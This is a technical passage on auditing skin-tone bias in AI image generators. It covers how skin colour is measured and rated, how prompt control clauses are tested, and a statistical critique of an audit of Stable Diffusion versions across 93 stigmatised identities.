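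However, Balestri's software keeps only the largest colour groups instead of averaging the whole face, so a small patch of blush might form its own group and drop out. For makeup to explain the difference between women and men, it would have to cover a lot of skin or blend into the main groups. Balestri also noticed that the models often drew men in flatter, cooler light. If that light made the men measure lighter, the white balance didn't fully correct for it. He didn't test either explanation, so the models may simply have given women darker skin.

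An auditor could check for blush by measuring the forehead and cheeks separately. If women are darker than men only on the cheeks, makeup is the likely cause. If the difference is the same on the forehead, blush can't explain it, though foundation still could. The prompt can also specify no makeup, as in the stricter template from Maurya and colleagues, but the auditor then has to check that the images of every group show none.

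### Ratings by people and language models

Instead of measuring pixels, an auditor can show each picture to a person or a language model and ask for a Monk rating. Maurya and colleagues did this in their study of income and skin tone. To choose a rater, they tested three models and 60 people on a public set of 1,515 photographs whose correct Monk steps are known:

| Rater | Average error in Monk steps | Exactly right |
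|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 19% |
| Best of the 60 people | 1.20 | 37% |
| Average of the 60 people | 1.46 | 26% |
| Worst of the 60 people | 1.60 | 19% |

GPT-5 mini had the smallest average error, although the best human rater was exactly right slightly more often. Each model rated the photographs three times with very similar results. GPT-4o mini gave no usable answer in about a quarter of its attempts, so its score would be misleading if it tended to fail on difficult photographs.

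The people were volunteers who scanned a code at a university in Munich, so the test doesn't show that models beat trained raters. The two raters Cho and colleagues trained had an average error of 0.61 on photographs from the same collection, well below GPT-5 mini's. The figure of 1.46 is also the average error of individuals, and averaging several people's ratings of the same picture should cancel some of their mistakes.

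Even trained raters often disagree about the exact step on a skin colour scale. In the study by Matias and colleagues, raters followed a ten-page protocol and had reference pictures beside them, yet they agreed on the exact step only 38.8% of the time and came within one step 88% of the time. They could also look at several photographs of the same person, which helps to separate skin colour from lighting, whereas raters of generated images usually get only one picture of each person.

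Groups can still be compared despite an average error of 0.93 if the errors are random, because random errors largely cancel over hundreds of images. Errors that go in one direction for one group would bias the comparison, for example if a model rated people in worn clothes as darker than they are. The average error ignores direction, so the test can't rule this out. The collection also shows only 19 people, too few to check for such a pattern across ethnic groups.

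The photographs were also real, while the audit used generated portraits. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that generated faces may differ in texture, realism and lighting, which could affect the ratings. An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by having trained people rate a few hundred of the generated images, including some from every group, and comparing their ratings with the model's.

No method in this section removes every source of error, and some add new ones:

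| Method | Error it removes or reduces | Error that remains or that it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Skin mask | Colour from eyes, lips, hair and background | Light, shine and makeup |
| Keeping the lightest groups of pixels | Beards and patches of shadow | Overall brightness, colour casts and makeup; gives more weight to shine |
| Keeping the largest groups of pixels | Small areas of glare, shadow or blush | Overall brightness, colour casts and widespread makeup |
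| Contrast equalisation | Some very dark or washed-out areas | Makeup and colour casts; can shift L* depending on the background |
| White balance from the background | Colour casts, if the brightest background pixels are neutral | Makeup and uneven light; adds a colour error if the reference is coloured |
| Albedo estimation | Some of the effect of brightness, direction and colour of light | Makeup; tends to make dark skin too light |
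| Trained classifier | Some of the effect of light | Can use facial features linked to ethnicity |
| Rating by a person or language model | Some of the effect of light | Influence from perceived race, clothes or background; models' accuracy on generated faces is uncertain |

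## Checking whether the controls worked

To find out what a control clause does, an auditor has to generate images with and without it. Wilson and colleagues put the same clause in every prompt, so comparing their images can't isolate its effect. Maurya and colleagues varied the visual wording in their study of family income and skin tone, but they added several instructions at once, and none concerned lighting.

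### Looser and stricter wording

Maurya and colleagues wrote four prompts for each of 210 occupations by combining two income levels with two sets of visual instructions:

| Part of the prompt | Looser wording | Stricter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "a [occupation] from a [income] income family" | Same |
| Format | "hyperrealistic portrait", "government ID card photo" | Same |
| Pose | "facing directly toward the camera" | Same |
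| Face | Not specified | "without makeup", "neutral expression" |
| Background | Not specified | "plain background" |
| Light | Not specified | Not specified |
| Other | No text | No text, no other people, "photorealistic" |

They sent each prompt once to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GPT-5 Image Mini and Grok 2 Image, for a total of 2,520 requests. They report 2,515 usable images after discarding 2 failed requests and 13 images without a human face, although those figures would leave 2,505. GPT-5 mini, the most accurate rater they had tested, then placed each face on the Monk scale.

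The looser prompt is called "uncontrolled", but it already asks for an ID photo, which implies a plain wall and flat light. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding a few words to a fairly strong control. It can't show how much effect the ID format itself had.

Skin tone also varied with occupation. The ten occupations with the lightest skin tones averaged 3.36 on the Monk scale, and the ten with the darkest, which included herdsman and auto rickshaw driver, averaged 5.25, a gap of 1.89 steps. But each occupation's average comes from only 12 images. Picking the extremes from 210 such averages would produce a gap of about 1.2 steps even if occupation had no effect, so the real differences are probably much smaller than the measured ones. Differences between occupations can't explain the income gap, because every occupation appears at both income levels.

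### How far the income gap shrank

Higher Monk steps are darker, so a negative gap means that the high-income portraits were lighter. Gemini's averages show how the comparison works:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | High income | Low income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser wording | 2.96 | 4.61 | −1.65 |
| Stricter wording | 2.81 | 4.24 | −1.43 |
| Change | −0.15 | −0.37 | +0.22 |

The bottom right figure is a difference in differences:

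(2.81 − 4.24) − (2.96 − 4.61) = −1.43 + 1.65 = 0.22

The stricter wording made both groups lighter, but it lightened the low-income faces more, so the gap narrowed by 0.22 steps, or 13%. The other two models followed the same pattern. The brackets give 95% intervals:

| | Gemini | GPT-5 | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income gap, looser wording | −1.65 (−1.84 to −1.46) | −1.69 (−1.84 to −1.53) | −0.95 (−1.18 to −0.72) |
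| Income gap, stricter wording | −1.43 (−1.61 to −1.25) | −1.52 (−1.70 to −1.34) | −0.64 (−0.85 to −0.43) |
| Reduction in the gap | 0.22 (−0.05 to 0.48) | 0.16 (−0.07 to 0.40) | 0.31 (0.00 to 0.61) |
| Effect of stricter wording on all faces | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.08) | −0.30 (−0.46 to −0.14) | −0.24 (−0.41 to −0.08) |

For all three models, the interval for the reduction includes zero, though only barely for Grok, so no single result is firm evidence that the stricter wording helped. The three results together are stronger evidence because the gap shrank in every model. The average reduction is 0.23, with a margin of about 0.16 if the three estimates are independent. The stricter wording therefore probably narrowed the gap, by roughly a sixth.

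The stricter prompt also made faces 0.24 to 0.30 steps lighter overall. The control may have worked as intended, for example if plain backgrounds came with brighter light or if removing makeup removed dark contouring. It could also mean that the models drew different people. The stricter prompt adds five instructions at once, so the results can't show which of them mattered.

Maurya and colleagues don't report whether the images matched those instructions. A large remaining gap could mean that the scene matters little, that the ID format had already made most backgrounds plain, or that the models didn't apply the extra instructions. Telling these explanations apart requires a manipulation check, which tests whether the clause changed the image as intended.

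### Average tone and the share of light faces

Maurya and colleagues also sorted the faces into light (steps 1 to 5) and dark (steps 6 to 10). On this measure, pooled over the three models, the stricter wording looks much more effective:

| Share of light faces | High income | Low income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser wording | 96.0% | 63.0% | 33.0 points |
| Stricter wording | 96.8% | 75.9% | 20.9 points |

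The gap in the share of faces counted as light shrank by more than a third, while the gap in average tone shrank by about a sixth, even though both come from the same ratings. This is because low-income faces averaged around step 5, right next to the cut-off between dark and light, so a small shift moved many of them across it. High-income faces also became lighter, which affected the gap in average tone, but nearly all of them already counted as light, so their share barely changed.

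With a different cut-off for light faces, the control could have seemed to do almost nothing. In Gemini's images, the reported gap in the share of light faces fell from 22.6 points under the looser wording to 10.1 under the stricter. If Gemini's ratings roughly follow a bell curve with the reported averages and spreads, counting only steps 1 to 3 as light would give gaps of 57 and 56 points.

The averages are the safer measure here because they don't depend on a cut-off. But they treat all steps on the Monk scale as equal when the steps actually differ in size, so comparing lightness (L*) would be better still.

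### Paired occupations and a rater that sees everything

Each occupation appears in all four prompts, but Maurya and colleagues analysed the images as if they were unrelated, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Comparing the prompts within each occupation would narrow the intervals by removing variation between occupations, such as when a model draws shepherds with dark skin under every wording.

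A paired analysis helps more when images of the same occupation are more strongly correlated. With pairing, the interval for the reduction would exclude zero for Gemini if the correlation were above about 0.3, for GPT-5 if it were above about 0.5, and for Grok at almost any positive correlation. The modest differences between occupations suggest a correlation below 0.3, so pairing would probably change the conclusion only for Grok. The images are public, so anyone can run this analysis.

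A more serious problem is that the rater, GPT-5 mini, saw the whole portrait, so the stricter wording could have changed its ratings by changing only the background or expression. A human rater would tend to see a face as darker against a white wall, the opposite of what happened, but a language model may not be subject to this illusion.

*TrueSkin* tested how well five other models that can read images sort people into six skin tone categories. It used about 7,300 pictures of people in varied light, roughly three-quarters of them AI-generated. The models chose the right category in 40% to 49% of cases and tended to choose categories that were too light. They also mistook shadow for pigment, and all five described a backlit person with brown skin as dark. A rater like this could rate a face as lighter just because the stricter wording had moved it out of shadow.

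An auditor could test whether a portrait's surroundings affected its skin tone rating by cutting out the skin, placing it on the same grey backdrop used for every portrait and asking for a second rating. If the income gap disappears, it came from clothes, background or other surroundings. If it remains, the difference is in the skin pixels, though lighting could still have caused it.

### Control words have their own associations

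Words that seem to describe only the scene can change who the model draws. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, added accessories and coloured hats to occupation prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and scored the gender imbalance in the images, where 0 means equal numbers of men and women. Adding a scarf to the prompt for an assistant raised the score from below 0.6 to above 0.9.

Across all the additions, the average score fell from 0.96 to 0.69 for mechanics but rose from 0.59 to 0.68 for secretaries. The average over all the occupations was 0.69 both with and without the additions, so an auditor who checked only that figure would have concluded that the extra words had no side effects. A control clause needs to be checked separately for each group, because an effect that differs between groups biases comparisons between them.

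Adding a word to a prompt can also change the setting of the image. Li and colleagues noticed that assistants in pink hats often appeared outdoors among fields and trees, perhaps because pink hats are rare in offices. The outdoor setting changes the light on the face, even though the prompt specifies only a hat.

Asking for a particular expression may also change who the model draws. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025) found in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* that adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. They were searching for wordings that produce strong bias, so most phrases will have a smaller effect, but nobody has shown that "neutral expression" leaves the proportion of men and women unchanged. If it doesn't, average skin tone could change as well, since Balestri found that skin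 tone in two commercial models varied with the sex of the person drawn.

Words for light and weather can directly affect skin tone. When *TrueSkin* asked FLUX.1-dev for people with pale skin, only 49 of 200 images showed it. Of those 49, 33 came from the 40 images whose prompts mentioned things like snow or night. Only 16 of the other 160 images (10%) showed pale skin. The raters judged the person's skin, not the brightness of the picture, so the setting seems to have changed the skin tone itself. The word "daylight" in a prompt could likewise make skin lighter or darker.

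Negative instructions have a different weakness: models often fail to follow them. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts that ask for something with prompts that rule it out, such as a desk with a lamp and a desk without one. The paper's score is 1 if ruling the thing out always removes it and 0 if the wording makes no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, one of the models in the income experiment, scored only about 0.09.

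That number exaggerates the failure, because the detection software gave only moderate scores even to things the prompt had requested. But human raters confirmed that unwanted objects often stayed in the picture. Gautam and colleagues don't report a result for makeup, but "without makeup" has the same form as the requests that failed. An auditor who relies on that phrase should count the faces with visible makeup in each group.

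The position of the control clause may also matter. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?*, found that DALL-E 3 responded differently to "Asian US politician" and "US politician who is Asian", while Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly did not. For other pairs, Stable Diffusion or Firefly responded to the order. The study tested social terms, not lighting terms, but keeping the control clause in the same place in every prompt is easy.

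### How well models follow lighting words

No published study seems to have added a daylight clause alone to portrait prompts and measured its effect on the light or the skin. The closest evidence comes from images of objects and animals.

In *LumiCtrl*, Butt, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 400 prompts covering 20 objects and four kinds of light (tungsten, fluorescent, cloudy and shade). They estimated the colour of the light in each image and found that it stayed close to ordinary daylight, with no systematic shift towards the colour requested. They also examined the models' text encoders, which turn the prompt into numbers. The encoders grouped "6500K", a standard way of specifying the colour of daylight, with ordinary numbers instead of with words about light.

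If portraits behave the same way, the word "daylight" may have little effect, because the model would produce daylight without it. In that case, a daylit picture is no evidence that the clause worked, and an auditor shouldn't expect a more technical specification to work better. However, *LumiCtrl* examined older types of encoder, and models that use a language model to encode the prompt may follow technical terms more closely.

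Stable Diffusion XL also responds poorly to requests for a direction of light. In *Training-Free Light-Guided Text-to-Image Diffusion Model via Initial Noise Manipulation*, Morita, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked for cats and dogs lit from the left or the right. The shadows fell on the correct side in 52% to 53% of images, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Changing the starting noise instead of the words raised this to between 77% and 79%, but it also tended to change the animals' pose, turning them towards the light.

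Light and background are also hard to change independently. In *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models*, Witteveen and Andrews (2022) added lighting phrases to prompts for an early version of Stable Diffusion while keeping the seed fixed. "Beautiful volumetric lighting" made little difference, but "ambient lighting" could change the picture's content substantially, and lighting phrases often changed the background. An auditor who adds "daylight" to a prompt may therefore change the background too.

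### Testing the background and light clauses separately

A better experiment would run both the group prompt and the baseline prompt with neither clause, with each clause alone, and with both. In the template from Wilson and colleagues, the two clauses are "neutral background" and "daylight". There would be eight prompts for the first group and four for each further group, since all the groups can share one baseline.

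For each combination of clauses, the auditor calculates the skin gap, meaning the group's average L* minus the baseline's. Here are some invented results:

| Skin gap in L* | Without "daylight" | With "daylight" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "neutral background" | −8.0 | −5.0 |
| With "neutral background" | −6.0 | −3.5 |

Adding "daylight" shrinks the gap by 3.0 points without "neutral background" and by 2.5 with it, an average of 2.75. Adding "neutral background" shrinks the gap by 2.0 points without "daylight" and by 1.5 with it, an average of 1.75. An auditor who tested only the two phrases together would know that they removed 4.5 points, but not that light accounted for most of the reduction.

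With 100 images per prompt and a standard deviation of 8, the margin for each clause's average effect is about 2.2 points. In this example, the effect of "daylight" would be distinguishable from chance, but the effect of "neutral background" would not. Because all 800 images contribute to both estimates, crossing the clauses takes fewer images than running two separate experiments with the same precision.

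A control clause with no visual meaning, such as "taken on a Tuesday", is worth testing to measure the effect of extra words alone. The neutral slot entry "who has a sister" serves the same purpose.

The auditor also has to allow for chance when comparing wordings. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) measured how much the percentage of men varied across five templates, with 20 images for each. The standard deviation rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and the paper concludes that the newer model is more sensitive to wording. But with 20 images, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 11 points when half the people are men, and about 7 when 90% are. The newer model was less biased on average, so its percentages were probably closer to half, where chance variation is largest, and much of the increase could come from using so few images per template.

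### Measuring the scene

The skin gap alone can't show whether the clauses worked, so the auditor also has to measure the scene for each group. The background is the easy part, because software can mask out the person and calculate the average L*, a* and b* of the remaining pixels and how much they vary within the image. A plain grey wall should have little variation, with a* and b* near zero.

Light is harder to measure. *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which image models insert a matte grey ball into a photograph. The ball's shading shows where the light comes from, and any tint shows the light's colour. The researchers compared the results with a real ball photographed in the same place. Across 16 models, typical errors in direction ranged from 11° to 35°, while most errors in colour were small. An auditor could insert such a ball beside each generated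 person and compare the lighting between groups.

The models tended to light the ball too much from the front, which would hide some of the difference between groups. For the typical model in the study, a real side-to-side difference of 30° might appear as only about 17°. FLUX.1 Fill had the smallest error in direction and did well on colour, so it would be a sensible choice.

The face itself can also show where the light comes from. Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, points out that three-dimensional models of faces have become good enough to recover the lighting from pictures of people. A cruder method is to compare the two cheeks. They have nearly the same pigment, so if one is consistently much brighter, the light is coming from that side. Methods that rely on shadows suit portraits less well. For example, *VISTAR* (2025) infers the light direction from pairs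 of objects and their shadows, and a picture of a face in front of a plain wall may not contain any such pairs.

None of these methods measures the brightness of the light, which matters most for L*, because they can't separate it from the shade of the surface. Asking for a ball of a known grey doesn't solve this, since the ball's brightness hardly changed when Giroux and colleagues specified its shade in the prompt. For skin with an L* of 60, the light on the two groups' faces would have to match within about 4% to keep the lighting error below one point, and no current method can confirm that from the picture.

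### What would count as success

The control works if the background and light match across groups when the clause is present. The auditor should decide in advance how close a match has to be, and should require the whole 95% interval for the difference to fall within that limit. In a small sample, a difference could be large and still not be statistically significant.

| Background and light | Skin gap when the clause is added | What it suggests |
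|---|---|---|
| Differed between groups, and match with the clause | Shrinks | The scene probably explained part of the gap |
| Differed between groups, and match with the clause | Stays the same | The scene probably explained little of the gap |
| Still differ with the clause | Any result | The control failed, and the gap still mixes scene and skin |
| Matched even without the clause | Changes | The clause probably changed the people drawn |

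A smaller gap in skin lightness (L*) is not enough to show that a control worked, because dimming every picture equally would also shrink the gap, as would a clause that made the model draw white people in both groups. The auditor should therefore also compare the sex, apparent race, age and makeup of the people in pictures generated with and without the clause. If adding "neutral background" turns half of the women in the baseline into men, the clause is not a harmless control, even if the backgrounds match.

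When a clause fails, the auditor can reword it, but should choose between wordings by how well they match the scenes, not by the skin gap they produce. Keeping the wording with the smallest gap tends to understate the model's bias, and keeping the one with the largest gap tends to overstate it. The chosen wording then needs a final check on new images, because the best of several wordings may have matched the scenes partly by luck.

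## Reading the results of a full audit: 93 stigmatised identities

The audit by Wilson and colleagues can't isolate the effect of its control clause, but it includes a baseline prompt for each of the three versions of Stable Diffusion tested. Comparing the groups with that baseline separates changes that affected all groups from those that affected only particular ones.

### Design and main results

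The 93 identities come from a list of socially devalued traits that Pachankis and colleagues published in 2018. They include 20 diseases, 12 physical traits, 11 disabilities and seven ethnicities, along with entries such as "atheist", "homeless" and "working class or poor". Wilson and colleagues used 94 prompts, including the baseline, and generated 50 images per prompt with each of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, for a total of 14,100 images before exclusions.

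| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| L*, stigmatised identities | 66.49 | 59.56 | 57.49 |
| L*, baseline | 66.84 | 58.13 | 58.29 |
| Hue angle, stigmatised identities | 41.71° | 44.32° | 51.62° |
| Hue angle, baseline | 48.09° | 47.00° | 54.95° |
| Mean ΔE within a prompt, stigmatised identities | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |
| Mean ΔE within a prompt, baseline | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |

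Wilson and colleagues report that XL's skin tones are 13.53% darker and 23.76% less red than those of previous models, but both figures compare XL with version 1.5. XL's skin tones are only 3.5% darker than those of 2.1, because more than three-quarters of the darkening had already happened in 2.1. Most of the change in hue came with XL.

The hue angle rose by 23.76%, which isn't the same as a 23.76% fall in the amount of red. This rise means the ratio of red to yellow (a* to b*) fell by about 29%. Stating the rise as 9.9° is clearer.

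### What changed for everyone

Between 1.5 and XL, average lightness fell by 9.00 points for stigmatised identities and by 8.55 points for the baseline, whose prompts named no stigma. The baseline therefore darkened about 95% as much as the stigmatised identities. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline darkened, but they still interpret the overall darkening as a growing association between stigma and dark skin.

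The stigmatised average minus the baseline is −0.35 in version 1.5, +1.43 in 2.1 and −0.80 in XL. Each baseline average comes from at most 50 images, so chance could shift these differences by two or three points. The audit therefore gives no good evidence that any version drew stigmatised people with darker skin, on average, than other people.

This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that stigmatised people tend to be darker in most cases. Wilson and colleagues sort the identities into 12 categories. In XL, seven categories, which together contain 56 of the 93 identities, were lighter on average than the baseline. Seven categories were also lighter in version 1.5, and eight were in 2.1. The significance tests for category averages compare each version with the one before it, so they can't show whether a category differs from the baseline.

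The conclusion that stigmatised people are redder has better support. In XL, all 12 categories were redder than the baseline, by 3.3° on average, which chance would not easily produce. However, slightly less yellow lighting could explain a difference of that size. The result also doesn't fit the paper's account of stigma. Wilson and colleagues treat XL's yellower skin as a bad sign, citing research that people with yellower skin face more discrimination. By that reasoning, the baseline has the more stigmatised hue in XL.

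### What changed for particular groups

The step from 2.1 to XL is more informative about particular groups, because the baseline's lightness hardly moved:

| | L* in 2.1 | L* in XL | Change | Change minus the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.13 | 58.29 | +0.16 | |
| All stigmatised identities | 59.56 | 57.49 | −2.07 | −2.23 |
| Black/African American | 45.88 | 32.68 | −13.20 | −13.36 |
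| Other six ethnicities | 56.2 | 51.7 | −4.6 | −4.8 |
| Working class or poor | 52.93 | 38.06 | −14.87 | −15.03 |

The row for the other six ethnicities is calculated from the category average, assuming each identity counts equally. With 50 images per prompt, chance could account for a difference of roughly 5 points in the last column for a single identity. The results for Black and poor people are far outside that range, so something about these two prompts changed between versions.

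Wilson and colleagues write that darkening to this extent is "unique to this racial identity", meaning Black/African American, and attribute it to increased stereotyping. But their table shows a larger fall for "working class or poor", so any explanation has to cover both prompts. Stereotyping could still explain both, since XL may have come to associate poverty more strongly with dark skin, which would also be a serious bias.

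The "working class or poor" result also comes from one prompt that combines two descriptions. XL might, for example, have drawn labourers with tanned or dirty faces. But the category for manual and service work averaged 59.60 in XL, slightly lighter than the baseline, which is some evidence against this. "Poor" therefore seems more likely than "working class" to explain the result, but testing that requires a separate prompt for each.

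### How much light could explain

Suppose XL drew people with identical skin for every prompt and changed only the brightness of the light. The luminance formula then gives the amount of dimming that would produce each group's average:

| XL images | L* | Gap from baseline | Reduction in light needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed category, including homelessness and criminal records | 55.14 | −3.15 | 12% |
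| Ethnicity, all seven | 48.94 | −9.35 | 33% |
| Working class or poor | 38.06 | −20.23 | 61% |
| Black/African American | 32.68 | −25.61 | 72% |

This is a rough calculation from published averages. It treats each group as one face and makes the same simplifying assumptions about light and cameras as before.

Few viewers would notice a 12% reduction in light in a portrait, so lighting could easily explain the result for the mixed category. A 61% reduction is almost one and a half photographic stops, each of which halves the light. That difference would be conspicuous between two sets of portraits that are all supposed to show daylight.

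A smaller difference in light could still explain part of the gap. Suppose the portraits of poor people were dim enough to lower the baseline's lightness by 6 points, the largest change in the relighting test by Thong and colleagues. Correcting for that would raise the portraits' average from 38.06 to 42.8, leaving a gap of 15.5 points.

Lighting could explain the whole gap only if XL dimmed nearly all the portraits of poor people by a similar amount. If half of them matched the baseline, the other half would need an average L* of about 18, which is nearly black. A typical image would then have a ΔE of 15 to 20 from the prompt's average colour, but the mean in the audit was only 6.57.

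Photographs of real people show that differences this large can come from something other than skin. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, compared photographs of 345 people taken over several years in one building with standard office lighting. The lightness of the same person's face varied by 38 or 39 points on average between their lightest and darkest photographs, and much of this variation came from the cameras. The average difference between Black and White participants was only 13 points.

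However, these are ranges over about 18 photographs per person, and random variation largely cancels in an average. A range of 38 points over 18 photographs implies a standard deviation of roughly 10. At that level, if two prompts each produced 50 images of people with identical skin, their averages would rarely differ by more than about 4 points. For identical skin to produce a gap of 20, conditions would have to differ consistently between the prompts. XL could have learned such a difference if photographs captioned as showing poor people tend to be darker, but nobody has tested this.

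A modest difference in brightness is therefore unlikely to explain the results for Black and poor people. The calculation can't rule out a large, consistent difference in brightness, or show how much of the gap comes from pigment. XL could also have drawn dirt, a tan or makeup, which change the colour of a face even under the same light.

### A technical limit on brightness

Part of the change between versions may come from how the models were trained. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* that Stable Diffusion up to version 2.1 almost always generated pictures of medium overall brightness, even for prompts such as "solid black background".

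They traced this to the noise that developers add to pictures during training. Even at the noisiest step, about 7% of the original picture's signal remained, enough to reveal its overall brightness, and the model learned to rely on that clue. When the model generates a new picture, it starts from pure noise, which averages out to medium brightness, so the picture also has medium brightness.

One remedy is offset noise, which randomly brightens or darkens the whole noisy picture during training so that the model stops relying on the picture's average brightness. Podell, English and colleagues (*SDXL*, 2023) used it in the last stage of training Stable Diffusion XL. Lin and colleagues found that it lets Stable Diffusion produce very bright and very dark pictures, though these may be brighter or darker than the training data justifies.

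This could have widened the gap between groups. Medium brightness corresponds to an L* of about 53, close to that of the baseline's skin. A portrait of someone with much darker skin is harder to keep at medium brightness, so version 2.1 may have lightened the skin, the background or both. Without that limit, XL could draw the same person darker, even if it had learned the same things about race and poverty as version 2.1.

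The evidence for offset noise as the explanation is mixed. It would explain the stable baseline and the large falls for the darkest groups. But it should also have moved lighter groups away from the middle, and the lightest category in 2.1, sexuality, fell from 65.10 to 61.57. XL also differs from 2.1 in its size, training data and text encoders, so these results can't isolate the effect of offset noise.

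An auditor could test this fairly directly by running the Black/African American and baseline prompts on both the original Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the corrected version that Lin and colleagues published. If the gap widens after the correction, the brightness limit was hiding part of it. Lin and colleagues also trained the corrected model on additional images, so the fairest comparison is with a model that had the same extra training without the correction, as in their experiment.

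XL also frames its subjects differently. Podell and colleagues explain that earlier versions often cut off heads because developers had cropped the training pictures at random. XL receives the crop position as an extra input, which lets it centre the subject. Cutting off part of a face changes which skin can be measured, so this too could affect comparisons between versions.

### Whether XL draws less variety

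Wilson and colleagues compare the spread of skin tones in generated images with the spread in three collections of real faces. These are their standard deviations:

| Images | L* | Hue angle |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10.94 | 13.54° |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 11.09 | 13.75° |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 8.16 | 7.33° |
| Chicago Face Database, controlled photographs | 10.06 | 5.38° |
| CelebA, celebrity photographs from the web | 10.74 | 13.56° |
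| FFHQ, photographs from the web | 12.00 | 16.68° |

XL's hue varies about half as much as hue in the web photographs. But those photographs were taken in all kinds of light, while every prompt in the audit specified daylight and a neutral background. If the control clause works, hue should vary less in the generated images than in the web photographs, even when the people shown are equally diverse.

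The Chicago photographs are a better comparison for hue because their lighting was controlled, and XL's hue varies 36% more than theirs. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the Chicago collection may vary less because it is small, but this is unlikely because 739 faces are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 0.3°.

XL's spread in lightness is 19% narrower than Chicago's. This suggests limited variety, but not necessarily a bias linked to stigma. The Chicago researchers recruited people from several ethnic groups, while 86 of the 93 identities don't specify ethnicity. A model that draws a similar default person for most of those prompts would have a narrow spread.

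Better prompt following could also explain some of the fall in variety between versions. Suppose, to take invented figures, that differences in skin give L* a standard deviation of 6 in both 2.1 and XL, and that differences in light contribute 9.3 in 2.1 but only 5.5 in XL. If the two sources are independent, the combined standard deviations are:

√(6² + 9.3²) = 11.1

√(6² + 5.5²) = 8.1

These nearly match the actual results, even though the range of skin tones is the same in both versions. Podell and colleagues report that XL follows prompts better than its predecessors, but didn't test lighting words. The audit can't show how much of the fall came from more consistent light and how much from more similar people.

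The same problem affects ΔE within a prompt. Dimming the light on a single face by a fifth produces a ΔE of about 5, the threshold Wilson and colleagues use for a noticeable difference. *Dermoscopy and skin imaging light sources* reports that, for real skin, the ΔE between two colours also depends on the light source.

Wilson and colleagues also apply the threshold of 5 to the wrong distance. The threshold is for comparing two skin tones side by side, but they measure how far each image is from the prompt's average. Two images can each be 4 from the average and 8 from each other. If the colours roughly follow a bell curve, two random images are typically about 1.4 times as far apart as an image is from the average. Wilson and colleagues call the mean ΔE of 5.04 for XL's ethnicity prompts nearly imperceptible, but two typical images from the same prompt would be about 7 apart.

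### Whether stigmatised people look more alike

Wilson and colleagues report in the text of their paper that 64.82% of XL's images of stigmatised people are closer to their prompt's average colour than the baseline images are on average. They give 60.29% for XL in the abstract, but in the text that figure is for version 2.1. They conclude that images of most stigmatised identities vary less than images of people without a stigma.

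A figure above 50% is weak evidence for this. Distances from an average usually include a few large values that raise the mean, so more than half of the images fall below it even when two groups are equally varied. For example, in version 1.5, 60.48% of stigmatised images fell below the baseline's mean distance, although the stigmatised identities had the higher mean (8.17 against 7.98).

In XL, the mean variety scores are 4.56 for stigmatised identities and 4.79 for the baseline, a small difference. From 2.1 to XL, variety fell by 46% for stigmatised identities and 43% for the baseline, so nearly all of the loss was common to both. Seven of the 12 categories in XL were more varied than the baseline.

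The abstract also reports that Stable Diffusion makes racial and ethnic groups look especially alike. That was true of version 1.5, where ethnicity had the second-lowest ΔE of any category, but in XL the images for ethnicity prompts varied more than those for the baseline and most other categories.

XL separated the categories more than 2.1 did. Their average lightness ranged over about 12 points in 2.1 and 25 in XL, even though images from the same prompt became more alike. A user comparing prompts could therefore notice a stronger association between skin tone and identity, which measuring variety within each prompt would not reveal.

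### The claim about multiracial people

Wilson and colleagues report that 2.1 and XL show hypodescent, the practice of assigning someone of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. Their evidence is that both models drew multiracial people with an average L* of 60 or less, which they count as dark. They argue that this depiction is misleading because most multiracial people in the United States identify as White and another race.

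But the baseline was also below 60 in both models, at 58.13 and 58.29, so by the same test they also draw a person of no stated race as dark. Whether a face falls below 60 also depends on how the software averages the skin. Wilson and colleagues follow the method and cut-off of Thong and colleagues, but they describe averaging the three largest groups of pixels, while Thong and colleagues kept the three lightest. For the invented face used earlier to explain that method, the two rules give 59.3 and 65.2, on opposite sides of 60.

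The link Wilson and colleagues propose to the text encoder is also uncertain. They cite an earlier study that found hypodescent in CLIP, a model that connects images with text. According to Podell and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes prompts with CLIP alone, 2.1 uses a retrained counterpart called OpenCLIP, and XL uses both. Yet Wilson and colleagues report hypodescent only in 2.1 and XL. OpenCLIP may have learned a similar association, but they didn't test that.

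A proper test of hypodescent needs prompts for both parent groups, but the audit has no White prompt because its list covers only stigmatised identities. An auditor could compare "a person who is Black and White" with "a person who is Black" and "a person who is White". Suppose the Black average is 33 and the White average is 63, with a midpoint of 48. Mixed averages of 38 and 48 would both count as dark, but only 38 would be evidence that the model draws people with both identities closer to its Black images.

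### Limits of the audit

Wilson and colleagues caution that light and background may still vary by identity. They also note that their skin-detection software was trained on real faces and may work less well on generated ones. If it mistook clothes or shadow for skin more often in some groups, their averages would be wrong even under identical light.

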